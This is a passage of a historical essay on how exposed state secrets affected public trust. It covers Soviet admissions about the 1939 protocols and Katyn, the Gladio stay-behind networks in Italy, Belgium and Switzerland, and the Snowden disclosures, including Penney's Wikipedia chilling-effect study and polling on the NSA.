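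The next admission concerned the nonaggression pact that the Soviet Union signed with Nazi Germany in August 1939. In secret protocols to the pact and a second treaty that September, the two governments divided Eastern Europe. The United States had published the German copies in 1948, and Soviet officials had dismissed them as forgeries. In June 1989 deputies from the Baltic republics of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania demanded an inquiry. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Probe of Baltic States’ Takeover OKd* reported that Gorbachev supported one but said West Germany had been unable to produce the original. The CIA (1989) reported in August that the inquiry commission's draft was said to recommend admitting that the protocols existed, and that Gorbachev was reportedly holding back the findings until after the pact's fiftieth anniversary.

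The Congress of People's Deputies, the new and partly elected Soviet parliament, admitted on December 24 that the protocols were real and declared them invalid from the moment of signing. Its resolution, *On the political and legal assessment of the 1939 Soviet-German Non-Aggression Treaty* (1989), said that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had hidden the negotiations even from the party's Central Committee, and called the signing "an act of personal power". The deputies relied on copies and on how closely later events had followed them, because nobody had found the original in Soviet archives. It turned up in the party's own archives in 1992.

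In April 1990 the Soviet government also admitted that its secret police had murdered thousands of captured Polish officers fifty years earlier, many of them in the Katyn forest near Smolensk. After German troops announced in 1943 that they had found the graves, a Soviet commission blamed the Germans. Few Poles believed the commission, and a committee of the US Congress rejected its finding in 1952. In its 1990 statement, the Soviet government blamed the police chief, Lavrenty Beria, and his subordinates. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin's government released the order to shoot the prisoners, which Stalin and other party leaders had signed.

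Both times, Soviet leaders admitted the crime but blamed it on a few dead men, as Khrushchev had done. The documents showing the party leadership's role in Katyn came out only after the party had lost power.

### The argument in the Baltic republics

People in the Baltic republics already knew what had happened in 1939 when the Congress made its admission. In November 1988, over a year earlier, sociologists asked 4,133 students across the Soviet Union which events had most affected their nations. JPRS's *Sociological Studies* (1990), an American government translation of a Soviet journal, reports that 76% of Estonian students, 75% of Lithuanians and 34% of Latvians named the arrival of Soviet troops after the pact and the annexation of 1940 as a negative event.

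The admission still mattered because it changed what Baltic politicians could argue. Officially, the three countries' parliaments had asked to join the Soviet Union in the summer of 1940. Now the Soviet parliament had conceded that Stalin used an illegal bargain with Hitler to give neighboring countries ultimatums, in breach of treaties promising to respect their sovereignty. If the three countries had joined under an unlawful threat, their consent was invalid, so they had never legally been part of the Soviet Union and had no need to secede.

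On March 11, 1990, Lithuania's parliament declared that it was restoring the independence the country had lost in 1940. In April Moscow passed a law that let a republic leave only after a two-thirds vote in a referendum and a transition of up to five years. The Lithuanians replied that the law did not apply to them because their country had never lawfully joined the Soviet Union.

The Congress had not gone that far. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, argues that the Congress did not acknowledge in its decisions, directly or indirectly, that the Soviet Union had occupied Estonia. The deputies condemned the protocols but did not declare the annexation void. The Baltic politicians had to draw that conclusion themselves, but it followed closely from facts that Moscow could no longer dispute.

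The admission was also partly a result of the movement it helped. Lipinsky's *Lithuanians, Estonians, and Latvians* describes the Baltic peoples as leading glasnost in the writing of Soviet history. Estonia had declared its own laws supreme in November 1988. On the pact's anniversary in August 1989, before the Congress made its admission, between one and two million people formed a human chain across the three republics to protest the pact.

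Elsewhere, the protocols were one more of Stalin's crimes. In the Baltic republics, they directly affected the party's right to rule because it had little other claim to power there. Only 4% of students from the native peoples of the Baltic republics and Moldavia, which the Soviet Union had also annexed in 1940, considered the revolution of 1917 a positive event in their nation's history, compared with 46% of Russian students in Russia, Ukraine and Belorussia.

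### What the polls recorded

National polling began too late to measure trust before glasnost. In *The Memory of Perestroika Remains a Serious Trauma for Russia* (2025), Denis Volkov, director of the Russian polling organization Levada Center, dates the first regular surveys to late 1988 or early 1989. Nobody knows what share of Soviet citizens accepted the party's right to rule in 1985, and it would have been risky for most people to tell a stranger that they did not.

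*Muscovites on Elections* (Demidov, 1990) gives slightly earlier figures for Moscow. Before a party conference in the summer of 1988, 3% of Muscovites expected the party's authority to decline. Afterward, 17% thought it had declined and 23% thought it had grown. A year later, 70% said confidence in the party was falling. Respondents were judging the mood around them rather than reporting their own trust, and Moscow was more political than most of the country.

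In a wider survey of 2,485 people in late 1989, the party and its youth organization ranked at the bottom of a list of 15 institutions, according to *Religion's Image Rallies under Perestroika* (Walker, 1990). Nikolai Popov, a Soviet pollster, said people had once seen all institutions of power as a monolith but now told them apart. They thought better of the church, the press and elected bodies than of the party, the army and the ministries.

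By mid-1990 only 20 to 25% of citizens were "consistent supporters" of the party and 35 to 40% were "principled critics", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Social Scientists Gauge Their Country's Collapse*. People were also withdrawing their cooperation. The party had over 19 million members in January 1990, by McAllister and White's count, but White's *Communists and Their Party in the Late Soviet Period* reports that after 1989 membership fell, members paid their dues late, and party organizations in outlying republics broke away. In March 1990 the Congress removed the party's leading role from the constitution. This was a legitimacy crisis, which went further than the loss of public admiration for the FBI and the CIA in 1975.

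It is harder to tell how much of the party's loss of support came from the admissions. In *Civic Culture*, the sociologist Yuri Levada reports that the share of citizens who named Stalin and his legacy as the main cause of the country's problems rose from 13% in 1988 to 35% in 1989, though about two thirds still gave another answer. Levada also thought that blaming Stalin was a convenient way to avoid blaming the system's basic institutions. After 1989, he writes, the public lost interest in exposés of past abuses, just as support for the party was collapsing.

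### Shortages, nationalism and the use of force

Most people wanted perestroika to put goods in the shops. Volkov reports that in January 1989, 52% said full shelves would be a sign of real change, and 25% mentioned free speech. That autumn, 73% of people in the Russian republic said they often or constantly saw shortages of basic foods.

However, the economy does not easily explain why the crisis began. Aron (2011), in *The Truth About The Soviet Union*, points out that output grew by an average of 1.9% a year from 1981 to 1985, and that the country had survived far worse hardship without the state loosening control. He adds that real wages rose until 1990, although higher wages helped little when there was nothing to buy. The worst shortages came after the reforms had started. The National Interest's *How the Soviet Union Thought Itself to Death* dates the economic decline to the 1988 party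 conference, with regions withholding goods from one another as central control broke down.

The shortages damaged whoever was in office. Opponents of the party, who had no massacres to hide, won control of Moscow's city government in 1990, but their popularity there had also collapsed by January 1991, according to Green Left's *Soviet polls reveal changing moods*. The same article reports that 48% of people still favored a socialist society, so many who had given up on the party had kept some of its ideals.

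Nationalism accounts for much of the rest. The New York Review of Books traced the movements in the republics to long resentment of Moscow, the example of Eastern Europe in 1989 and the new freedom to organize. Admitting to the protocols gave the Baltic movements a legal case, but it does not explain why Russia, the largest republic, turned against the central government and declared its sovereignty in June 1990, since no foreign treaty had forced Russia into the union.

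Comparing 1956 with 1989 suggests that the use of force mattered most to whether Communist rule survived. Khrushchev's admissions also set off unrest, but he sent tanks into Hungary to suppress it. Gorbachev let the Communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. After Soviet troops killed 14 people in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, in January 1991, he did not order a general crackdown. The hard-liners who tried to seize power that August never stormed the Russian parliament.

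Glasnost also went deeper than Khrushchev's thaw. At an event described in the Wilson Center's *In the Beginning There Was the Word*, Aron said that the earlier debate was about Stalin's personality, whereas writers in the 1980s traced the country's sickness back to the founding of the system. In *The “Mystery” of the Soviet Collapse*, he argues that structural explanations fail unless they include people inspired by ideas, such as Aleksandr Yakovlev, who led the commission on the pact. If he is right, the admissions may have mattered more for their effect on officials, who would have had to order the shooting, than for what they taught the public, though polls of the public cannot test this.

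### China's closed history

China's Communist Party, by contrast, limited criticism of its past. In 1981 it adopted a resolution that called the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's violent campaign against supposed enemies within the party and society, a grave error, but ranked Mao's achievements above his mistakes. The party then treated the matter as settled. In a speech to officials soon after he became leader in 2012, Xi Jinping said the rejection of Soviet history, and of Lenin and Stalin, was a major reason for the Soviet collapse. Chinese officials call this kind of criticism "historical nihilism", and since 2018 it has been illegal to insult the party's official heroes.

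The Chinese party kept its history closed and is still in power, but this is weak evidence that silence saved it. It also sent the army against protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and the economy then grew rapidly for decades. The Soviet Union under Gorbachev did not sustain secrecy, force or growth for long, so comparing the two countries can't separate the effects of the three.

### Stalin's return

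The admissions did not permanently discredit Stalin among Russians. In the late 1980s only 12% named him among the greatest people of all time, according to a Levada sociologist quoted by the Kennan Institute. In 2025 the figure was 42%, the highest for anyone, according to Russia Matters' *Soviet Figures Still Dominate Russians’ Most Outstanding Global Figures List* (2025). The Levada Center's *Отношение к фигуре Сталина в июле 2026 года* (2026) found that in July 2026 more than half of Russians viewed him positively, a quarter were indifferent and about a tenth viewed him negatively. More than half also called him a great leader, a view that became dominant only in the 2020s.

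Almost all of these people must know that Stalin had people killed. DFRLab's *Stalin Revived and Admired in Russia* reports that in 2019, 46% of Russians said the human losses of his era were wholly or partly justified. A sociologist told The Moscow Times (2019) that people were coming to see him as a symbol of justice and an alternative to a government they thought unfair. Praise for Stalin can therefore be a complaint about the present, and it does not show that Russians want the party's monopoly back. People may also answer cautiously because Russia punishes dissent.

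The end of that monopoly has not become a source of pride either. The Levada Center's *События августа 1991 года в общественном мнении 35 лет спустя* (2026), a survey about the failed coup of August 1991, found that only 6% called the events a victory for a democratic revolution that ended party rule, while four in ten called them a tragedy.

Ukrainians, whose parents heard the same admissions, now view Stalin very differently from Russians. Dovhaniuk's *Poll* reports that 3% of Ukrainians had a positive attitude to him in June 2026 and 57% a negative one, and gives the positive share in Russia as 59%. A difference this large must owe more to how governments, schools and a war have since shaped views of the history than to the admissions themselves. The political changes have lasted better than the opinions. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are still independent and still date their statehood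 from before 1940.

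## Operation Gladio and the secret armies kept for defence

While Soviet leaders were deciding how much of their past to admit, governments in Western Europe were hiding armed groups that they had set up in case the Soviet army invaded. Most members of parliament had never heard of these groups. With help from the CIA and Britain's MI6, the governments had recruited people to stay behind enemy lines and organize a resistance. Intelligence officers called the groups *stay-behind networks*. The Italians named theirs Gladio, after the short Roman sword, and in 1990 journalists began to use the name for all of them.

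The networks resembled a concealed protector more than COINTELPRO or MKUltra did. Waiting for an invasion harmed nobody, and a guerrilla force has an obvious reason to hide from a future occupier. Much of the argument in 1990 was therefore about who had been in charge. A program has a *defensible purpose* if most of the people it is meant to protect would accept its aim if they knew about it. It has an *accountable overseer* if someone outside the program knows what it is doing, can stop it and has to answer to the public for it. A program can have a defensible purpose without an accountable overseer. For example, a government might have a good reason to bury rifles for a resistance movement but let only the people who buried them decide when to dig them up.

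### How the networks worked

William Colby, who helped set up the networks in Scandinavia and later ran the CIA, explained the reasoning in his 1978 memoir. In the Second World War, the Allies had armed resistance groups after the Germans arrived, using night flights and parachute drops that often went wrong. The CIA now wanted leaders, radios and explosives in place before any invasion. Colby's book appeared twelve years before the scandal, so the networks were not equally secret everywhere.

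The most detailed official record of the Italian network is a military intelligence document dated June 1, 1959, which Ganser (2006) translated into English in *The ghost of Machiavelli*. The plan was for 1,500 people ready to act and another 1,500 in reserve, in small groups that did not know one another. Recruits flew to a base in Sardinia in planes with blacked-out windows, and one later said he had no idea where he was. The CIA supplied weapons for 139 hidden stores, some under churches and cemeteries. Two committees at NATO's European military headquarters coordinated the national networks.

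### From a car bomb to Andreotti's admission

In 1972 a car bomb killed three policemen near Peteano in northeastern Italy, and investigators blamed the Red Brigades, a left-wing terrorist group. Felice Casson, a judge in Venice, reopened the case in 1984. He found that the police explosives expert who had pointed to the Red Brigades belonged to a far-right organization, Ordine Nuovo. The bomber, Vincenzo Vinciguerra, also belonged to it. He testified in 1984 that a secret force of civilians and soldiers existed inside the Italian state.

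In January 1990 Casson asked to search the archives of military intelligence. Prime Minister Giulio Andreotti agreed in July, and Casson found the Gladio documents there. He told a parliamentary commission on terrorism about them. The commission, led by Senator Libero Gualtieri, gave Andreotti sixty days to explain. The next day, August 3, Andreotti acknowledged the network but said it had ended in 1972. That date was convenient for him because it fit what he had told judges in 1974 and 1978, that the head of the secret services had ruled out any hidden organization.

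On October 9 a builder in Milan found a cache of letters by Aldo Moro, the former prime minister whom the Red Brigades murdered in 1978. In one of them, Moro mentioned the network's guerrilla training. On October 24 Andreotti admitted to parliament that Gladio still existed, and the government soon disbanded it.

Andreotti insisted that every prime minister had known about Gladio. Bettino Craxi, prime minister in the 1980s, denied this until he saw a document about it with his own signature. Francesco Cossiga, by then Italy's president, said he was proud that they had kept the secret for so long. General Gerardo Serravalle, who commanded Gladio from 1971 to 1974, had worried that some members were ready to start a civil war instead of waiting for an invasion. When the BBC asked why he hadn't closed it down, he said that was a decision for politicians. He was relying on them to supervise the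 network, but at least one could not remember that it existed. Telling a prime minister about a program does not make him an accountable overseer if he only signs a paper and asks nothing more.

### What the inquiries found

On November 22, 1990, the European Parliament passed its *Resolution on the Gladio affair*, which condemned the networks and called on governments to dismantle them. Members complained that the networks had "escaped all democratic controls" for over forty years and that the highest officeholders often knew nothing about them. They also asserted that judicial inquiries had shown military secret services, or uncontrolled branches of them, taking part in terrorism in some countries. Parliament had no power to investigate national security services, so it asked member states to do so. By 2000, according to Ganser, only Italy, Belgium and Switzerland, which was not a member,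 had held a parliamentary inquiry and published a report.

In Italy, two parliamentary bodies reached different conclusions. Statewatch's *Italian report on Gladio* quotes a draft in which Gualtieri called the network an illegal armed band that had "no justification" at any time and grew more dangerous and more illegal over the years. His commission's final report of April 1992, the Italian Parliament's *Relazione sull'inchiesta condotta sulle vicende connesse all'operazione Gladio*, has a chapter on Gladio's "progressive" constitutional illegitimacy. The parliamentary committee on the intelligence services had reported a month earlier. In a later hearing published by the Italian Parliament, a speaker named Ilari recalled that the committee had strongly disagreed with Gualtieri's commission and had relied on an opinion on Gladio's legality from the Council of State, the government's legal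 adviser.

The senators asked Admiral Fulvio Martini, the head of military intelligence, for the 1956 agreement with the CIA that Gladio was based on. He said he could release it only if the CIA consented, and the CIA refused. A foreign agency could therefore stop Italy's elected representatives from reading the terms under which a secret force operated in their country.

Prime Minister Paul-Henri Spaak authorized the early talks with foreign intelligence services about Belgium's network. Yet Wilfried Martens, prime minister for most of the 1980s, said he had never heard of it. A Belgian Senate inquiry reported in 1991 that it had found no substantive evidence linking the network to terrorism. But the intelligence services refused to give the senators the members' names, so the inquiry could not check whether any member was a suspect in an unsolved crime.

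### The bombings in Italy

Right-wing extremists carried out several of the worst attacks in postwar Italy, and some officials protected them. In December 1969 bombs in Milan and Rome killed 16 people, and intelligence officers later planted bomb parts at a left-wing publisher's villa. Italian courts convicted two military intelligence officers of planting false leads after the 1980 bombing of Bologna's railway station, which killed 85. Pellegrino (2001), in *Appunti per una relazione conclusiva*, notes that by 2001 the courts had reached final convictions for the attacks at Peteano and Bologna and for a train bombing. Whether Gladio had any part in these attacks is much less certain.

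The Swiss historian Daniele Ganser has made the best-known case that it did. He points out that the 1959 document lists "domestic upheaval" as well as invasion among the emergencies to prepare for, which he takes to mean that the Communist Party was also a target. The party agreed, and told parliament that it had always been the real enemy. Serravalle recalled that the CIA's station chief in Rome had made American money conditional on Gladio's readiness to deal with strikes, street protests and a Communist rise to power. Vinciguerra said that the secret force had taken on the job of stopping Italy from moving to the left. Casson concluded that the Peteano explosive was C4, which Gladio also stored.

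This evidence varies in strength. If Serravalle's account is accurate, the CIA tried to turn a force meant to fight foreign invaders against Italians, but preparing for unrest is different from bombing civilians. Vinciguerra had murdered three people and had a reason to present the state as his accomplice. Armies all over NATO used C4, so its presence in Gladio's stores doesn't show where the bomber got his explosive. Ganser conceded that an academic could not settle the question when Italian judges were still struggling with it.

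Ganser's critics object to his sources. In a 2005 book he described Field Manual 30-31B as perhaps the most important Pentagon text on the networks, but a congressional committee had heard in 1980 that it was a Soviet forgery. The document, supposedly a secret supplement to a US Army manual, advised American intelligence to infiltrate radical groups in allied countries and use them for violence if the local government was too passive about communism. A photocopy appeared in February 1976 on a bulletin board at the Philippine embassy in Bangkok, with a note from an anonymous "concerned citizen". Two Spanish publications printed the text in 1978.

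In January 2006 the US State Department accused Ganser of falling for a forged manual. The blogger u2r2h (2011) reproduced the department's statement under the title *GLADIO never existed (US government statement)*, which is misleading because the statement freely acknowledged that the networks had existed. The department also criticized the Greek writer Kleanthis Grivas, who had blamed Greece's network for killing Richard Welch, the CIA station chief whose death the Ford administration had used against Congress. The Greek terrorist group 17 November had killed Welch. CovertAction Magazine, which is hostile to the CIA, maintains that the manual was most likely genuine.

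The State Department had an obvious interest in calling the manual a fake, but a photocopy from an anonymous source is poor evidence whoever wrote it. The forgery does not prove the networks innocent, although the State Department wrote as if it did. Ganser still has the testimony of Vinciguerra and the retired generals. In *Erich Schmidt-Eenboom und Ulrich Stoll, Die Partisanen der NATO*, a review of a book on the German networks, Riegler (2018) writes that because sources were so scarce, people mixed a few established facts with rumors to confirm a transatlantic plot they already believed in. He cites Ganser as an example. On the present evidence, Gladio's involvement in the bombings is possible but unproven.

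### Switzerland's two scandals and the vote of 1998

Switzerland is a better test of how exposure affected the public, because its citizens can force a national vote on changing the constitution. In November 1989 a parliamentary commission revealed that the political police, who watched for threats to the state, had built up an archive. Menzi (2010), in *Nach indirektem Gegenvorschlag*, puts it at more than 900,000 index cards, mostly on left-wing people and organizations. The country had fewer than seven million inhabitants, but some cards covered organizations, so the total is not a count of citizens under surveillance. In March 1990, according to FECL's *Defeat for opponents of political policing*, 35,000 people demonstrated in Bern to have the political police abolished.

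That month parliament set up a second commission to find out whether the defense ministry kept similar files. In November 1990 the commission revealed P-26, a secret force trained to organize resistance to an occupier. *Building a Stay-Behind Resistance Organization* (Stringer, 2017), an admiring account by an American colonel, reports that P-26 had filled about half of its 800 planned positions. The government hired its leader on a private contract and employed its members through a front company. It kept the force outside the normal bureaucracy so that a defeated government could not surrender it along with the army. This also made P-26 hard for parliament to supervise in peacetime. Carlo Schmid, who led the commission, said he was shocked that such a thing was possible, and the government dissolved the force.

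The aim of P-26 was never secret. In a public 1973 report, the Swiss government announced that it was preparing for guerrilla warfare in occupied areas. Like the atomic bomb in Pozen's example, P-26 was a shallow secret if described as planning for resistance, and a deep secret if described as a private organization with its own weapons.

After parliament refused to abolish the political police, left-wing and Green politicians, trade unionists and artists launched a popular initiative in April 1990 to abolish it through the constitution. They collected signatures slowly and submitted them just before the deadline in October 1991, an early sign that the anger was fading. The government answered with a new law that limited preventive surveillance to serious dangers such as terrorism, violent extremism and espionage, and banned the police from collecting information on lawful political activity.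 The law also took away people's right to see their own files. Opponents tried to force a referendum on it but could not find enough signatures.

On June 7, 1998, 75.4% of voters rejected the initiative, on a turnout of 40%. It lost in every canton. Hardmeier and Scheiwiller (1998), in *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmungen vom 7. Juni 1998*, examined voters' reasons using a survey taken after the vote. Of those who answered a question about the initiative's subject, 36% did not know it. Only about a quarter of those who had voted yes gave distrust of the files as a reason. Those who had voted no mostly gave vague reasons, but 35% said that the state needed protection and 28% mentioned fighting crime or terrorism. People who distrusted the government were more likely to have voted yes than those who trusted it (34% compared with 21%), but about two thirds of the distrustful still voted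 to keep the political police.

The result is good evidence against a lasting legitimacy crisis. Even the harshest critics had sought change through the constitution's own procedure, and most voters preferred a reformed political police to none. But the result doesn't show that the Swiss had forgiven the police or trusted them as much as before 1989. They were choosing between abolishing the political police and accepting the new law, more than eight years after the scandal. They also weren't voting on P-26, which no longer existed. In 2016, 65.5% of voters approved wider surveillance powers, according to a press article excerpted in Statewatch's *Switzerland votes in favour of greater surveillance*. The article described the old scandal as overshadowing the vote, so people had not simply forgotten it.

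### Trust in Italy after Gladio

In Italy, the corruption investigations that destroyed the governing parties began with the arrest of a Socialist official in Milan in February 1992, only 16 months after Andreotti's speech. Ganser writes that Moro's letters left Andreotti's party, the Christian Democrats, badly discredited. Yet Andreotti stayed in office until June 1992. In the general election that April, before the investigations had reached most national leaders, the Christian Democrats won 30% of the vote, down from 34% in 1987. The two parties that grew out of the Communist Party won 22% between them, down from the Communists' 27% in 1987. They had presented themselves as Gladio's intended victims, so they should have gained if voters had been punishing the Christian Democrats for it.

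The collapse of the Soviet Union complicates this comparison too, because it hurt the former Communists and removed a reason to vote for the Christian Democrats as a barrier against them. Long before 1990, Italians had been among the people least satisfied with their democracy in Western Europe. Many on the left had suspected since the Milan bombing of 1969 that part of the state was protecting the bombers. Andreotti's admission may have convinced them that they were right, but polls would not show a fall in trust among people who already distrusted the state.

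## The Snowden disclosures: changes in behaviour and in opinion

Researchers have much better data on Edward Snowden's leaks than on Gladio. Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of its classified documents, and they began publishing in June 2013. By then Wikipedia was counting how often people read each article and Google was tracking what they searched for, so researchers could compare behaviour before and after the leaks. Pollsters also asked about the leaks within days.

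These records bear on both chilling effects, which are changes in what people do, and loss of trust, which is a change in what they think of the agency watching them. Either can happen without the other. A student who thinks the NSA does good work might still avoid looking up dirty bombs because an automated system might flag her as a suspect, while a lawyer who despises the agency might look them up on principle.

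### What the documents revealed

On June 5, 2013, the *Guardian* published a secret court order that required part of the telephone company Verizon to give the NSA records of all its customers' calls every day. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The next day the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* described PRISM, a program through which the NSA obtained foreigners' emails and other messages from companies such as Google and Microsoft. The first reports said the NSA could tap directly into the companies' servers. The companies denied it, and later accounts described a narrower arrangement in which the companies handed over particular targets' messages when ordered to. But in June 2013 many readers had reason to think the NSA could see almost anything they did online.

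Three months before Snowden's leaks, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who knew about the telephone program from classified briefings, asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir," and then "Not wittingly." After the leaks, he apologized for a "clearly erroneous" answer.

Some people had already suspected the program. *USA Today* had reported in 2006 that telephone companies were giving the NSA call records, and the Patriot Act of 2001, the law used to justify the program, was public. But that law let the government demand only records relevant to an investigation, and officials had secretly persuaded the surveillance court that everyone's call records could count as relevant.

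Reviewers and judges later rejected most of the case for the telephone program. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. A majority of the board also considered the program illegal. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the Patriot Act had never authorized it, and Congress passed a law that June ending the bulk collection. Officials had presented the case of a San Diego taxi driver, convicted of sending money to a Somali terrorist group, as the program's clearest success. In 2020 another appeals court upheld his conviction but said that the classified record did not support the officials' account. The board viewed PRISM more favourably, finding in July 2014 that the law permitted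 the core of the program and that the program had helped to uncover plots.

Secrecy had made it hard to bring such questions before an ordinary court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because Amnesty International and the other plaintiffs couldn't show that the agency was likely to watch them. In *Chilling Effects*, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) cites a colleague who called this a "brutal paradox", since only the government knew whom it was watching. The Verizon order helped the American Civil Liberties Union overcome this problem, because the ACLU was a Verizon customer. Its lawsuit led to the ruling of May 2015.

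### Forty-eight Wikipedia articles

Penney wanted to know whether the leaks made people avoid lawful reading. He needed articles that readers might hesitate to open, so he took a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media and chose the 48 articles that matched terms listed under terrorism, such as "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and "eco-terrorism". Readers didn't need to know about the list, because he used it only to get a set of sensitive topics that he had not picked himself.

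He then asked 415 people, recruited online, how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Their average rating was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Penney considered this noteworthy because it was higher than their ratings on his other questions, but it is still below the middle of the scale and closer to "unlikely" than to "likely".

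Penney added up the views of all 48 articles for each of the 32 months from January 2012 to August 2014, a total of over 81 million. The monthly average fell from about 2.8 million before the leaks to 2.2 million afterward. An average can't show whether readership was already falling, so he used an *interrupted time series*, a method that fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

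views = *a* + *b* × month + *c* × after + *d* × months since the leaks

Here *a* is the number of views at the start, and *b* is the monthly change in views before the leaks. "After" is 0 before the leaks and 1 afterward, so *c* measures a sudden jump or drop, and *d* measures how much the monthly change differed after the leaks. Views should drop and then recover if people were nervous for only a few weeks, but stay low or keep falling if the chill lasted.

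The estimated drop was 995,085 views a month, over 30% of the total for May 2013. The trend in monthly views did not change significantly. Two months stood out because Israel and Hamas were fighting in Gaza. In July 2014 the article on Hamas had 1.2 million views, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. When Penney left that article out, the sudden drop shrank to just under 25%, but the trend now changed too, from a rise of about 41,000 views a month before the leaks to a fall of about 26,000 a month after them. Removing the article was reasonable because a spike near the end of the series pulls up the trend line for the months after the leaks, but the evidence for a lasting chill depends on removing it.

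Penney also ran the analysis on other groups of articles, which he expected the leaks to leave alone.

| Articles | Sudden change in June 2013 | Trend afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | More than 30% down | No significant change |
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | Just under 25% down | Turned from rising to falling |
| 30 on terrorism that people rated most sensitive | 26% down | Turned from rising to falling |
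| Domestic security agencies and related topics, outliers removed | 19% down, not significant | No significant change |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and ports | 2% down, not significant | No significant change |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% down | No significant change |

The last row matters most. If readers were looking at 15% less of everything, only about 10 points of the 25% drop could be due to the leaks, as Penney acknowledges. The 30% figure that news reports often repeated is too high an estimate of the chilling effect.

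The comparison with domestic security articles also changes too much with the method to be a good basis for a precise estimate. Views of those articles fell by 19%, which was not statistically significant but was not much smaller than the 26% drop for the most sensitive articles. When Penney corrected for the tendency of one month's views to resemble the next, views of the security articles fell by only 7% and views of the terrorism articles by 25%, which supports his conclusion much better.

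### Objections and other evidence of a chill

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers*, a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, pointed out that Penney had counted only views from desktop computers. People were moving to phones in these years, so desktop views would have declined anyway. His figures for the whole of Wikipedia covered all devices, so they could not show this decline. The objection is stronger against the long decline than against the sudden drop in June 2013, because the move to phones was gradual.

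Penney also had few data points, with only 17 months before the leaks and 15 from June 2013 onward. The earlier period contains only one June, when many students stop studying. Another possible cause of the apparent drop is the Boston Marathon bombing on April 15, 2013. If it led more people to read articles on terrorism that April and May, the trend line for the months before the leaks would end too high, and a return to normal would look like a chilling effect. Penney notes that views in August 2014 were still lower than in the two months before the leaks, but this would also be true if those two months were unusually busy.

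The best support for his finding is a similar result from different data. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used the same government list of keywords to study Google searches, and asked people to rate how sensitive the terms were. After June 2013, searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5%. This estimate is rough too, because Google publishes only the relative popularity of searches, not the number of people making them. The two studies make a chilling effect of around 5 to 10% seem plausible, but neither can show how long it lasted.

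Other evidence suggests that most people changed little. In a 2015 study of web use, Sören Preibusch, a researcher at Microsoft, found that interest in privacy rose after the first leaks but soon faded. However, he looked for people who took steps to protect themselves, so he may have missed those who only avoided sensitive articles. When the Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in late 2014 and early 2015, 87% had heard of the surveillance programs. Pew's *How Americans have viewed government surveillance and privacy since Snowden leaks* (2018) reports that 25% of these people said they had changed how they used technology at least somewhat, and 34% said they had taken at least one step to hide information from the government. These figures are self-reported, and changing a privacy setting on a social network counted as a step.

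Penney thinks the chill occurs because people under surveillance avoid acts that might get them labeled as deviant, even when they don't fear prison. Almost nobody expected to be prosecuted for reading an encyclopedia. He developed this view in a 2025 book, also called *Chilling Effects*, arguing that surveillance makes people conform to what they think others expect. If he is right, a chill could outlast anger at the agency, because it depends on people believing that someone is watching, whether or not they trust the watcher.

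### Opinion of the program and of the agency

Pew Research Center's *Public Split over Impact of NSA Leak, But Most Want Snowden Prosecuted* (2013) found in mid-June that 48% of Americans approved of the government's collection of telephone and internet data to fight terrorism and 47% disapproved. In July 50% approved, but by January 2014 only 40% approved and 53% disapproved, according to Pew Research Center's *Obama’s NSA Speech Has Little Impact on Skeptical Public* (2014). Approval fell widely but unevenly between June and January, from 60% to 43% among Black Americans, from 60% to 40% among Hispanic Americans, and from 44% to 39% among white Americans.

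Opinion of the NSA itself barely moved. The Christian Science Monitor's *In post-Snowden era, NSA maintains surprisingly favorable image* reports that 54% of Americans viewed the agency favorably in the fall of 2013 and 51% in January 2015, a difference small enough to be chance. General trust also changed little, from 26% in January 2013 to 24% in February 2014.

But Pew took the first of the NSA ratings months after the leaks began. If the agency's reputation suffered in June or July 2013, these polls would miss it. They show only that opinion did not get much worse as more documents came out over the following year.

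Even with this gap, half the country still liked the NSA after the exposure, probably partly because of the agency's purpose. In June 2013, 53% of Americans believed that collecting the data had helped prevent terrorist attacks. Seven months later, the oversight board found almost no evidence that the telephone program had done so. In Pew's later survey, 82% thought it acceptable to monitor suspected terrorists, though 57% thought it unacceptable to monitor American citizens. People could therefore object to what the NSA was doing and still want the agency to exist.

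Few people could point to any harm the NSA had done them, whereas a scandal at the Department of Veterans Affairs in the same period had identifiable victims. Pew Research Center's *Most View the CDC Favorably; VA's Image Slips* (2015) shows that the department's favorable rating fell from 68% to 52% between October 2013 and January 2015, after reports that veterans had waited too long for medical care. The rating fell by at least 20 points among both Republicans and Democrats. So trust in an agency could still drop quickly in these years, and the veterans' scandal did far more damage than one in which everybody lost a little privacy. The comparison isn't exact, because the veterans' department had failed at its main job, while many people thought the NSA was taking its job too far.

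Party loyalty also limited the change in overall opinion. In 2006, when George W. Bush was president, 77% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told pollsters they would feel violated if the government had their telephone records. In 2013, under Barack Obama, 53% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said the same in response to a similar question. The national total rose by only six points, from 57% to 63%, because the fall among Democrats offset much of the rise among Republicans. Many people seem to have been judging the president in charge rather than the surveillance itself.

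Others weren't paying much attention. In January 2014 Obama announced changes to the NSA's programs, and half the public heard nothing about them. Pew found no difference in approval between people interviewed just before his speech and just after it. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) notes that most Americans don't discuss surveillance law in everyday conversation, and that the Snowden disclosures were probably the last time it was a mainstream national topic.

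Support for a leak does not necessarily mean hostility to the agency it exposed, as young people's answers show. In January 2014, 57% of adults under 30 said Snowden had served the public interest, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Yet a year later, 61% of the under-30s viewed the NSA favorably, compared with 40% of people aged 65 and over.

### Germany and Britain

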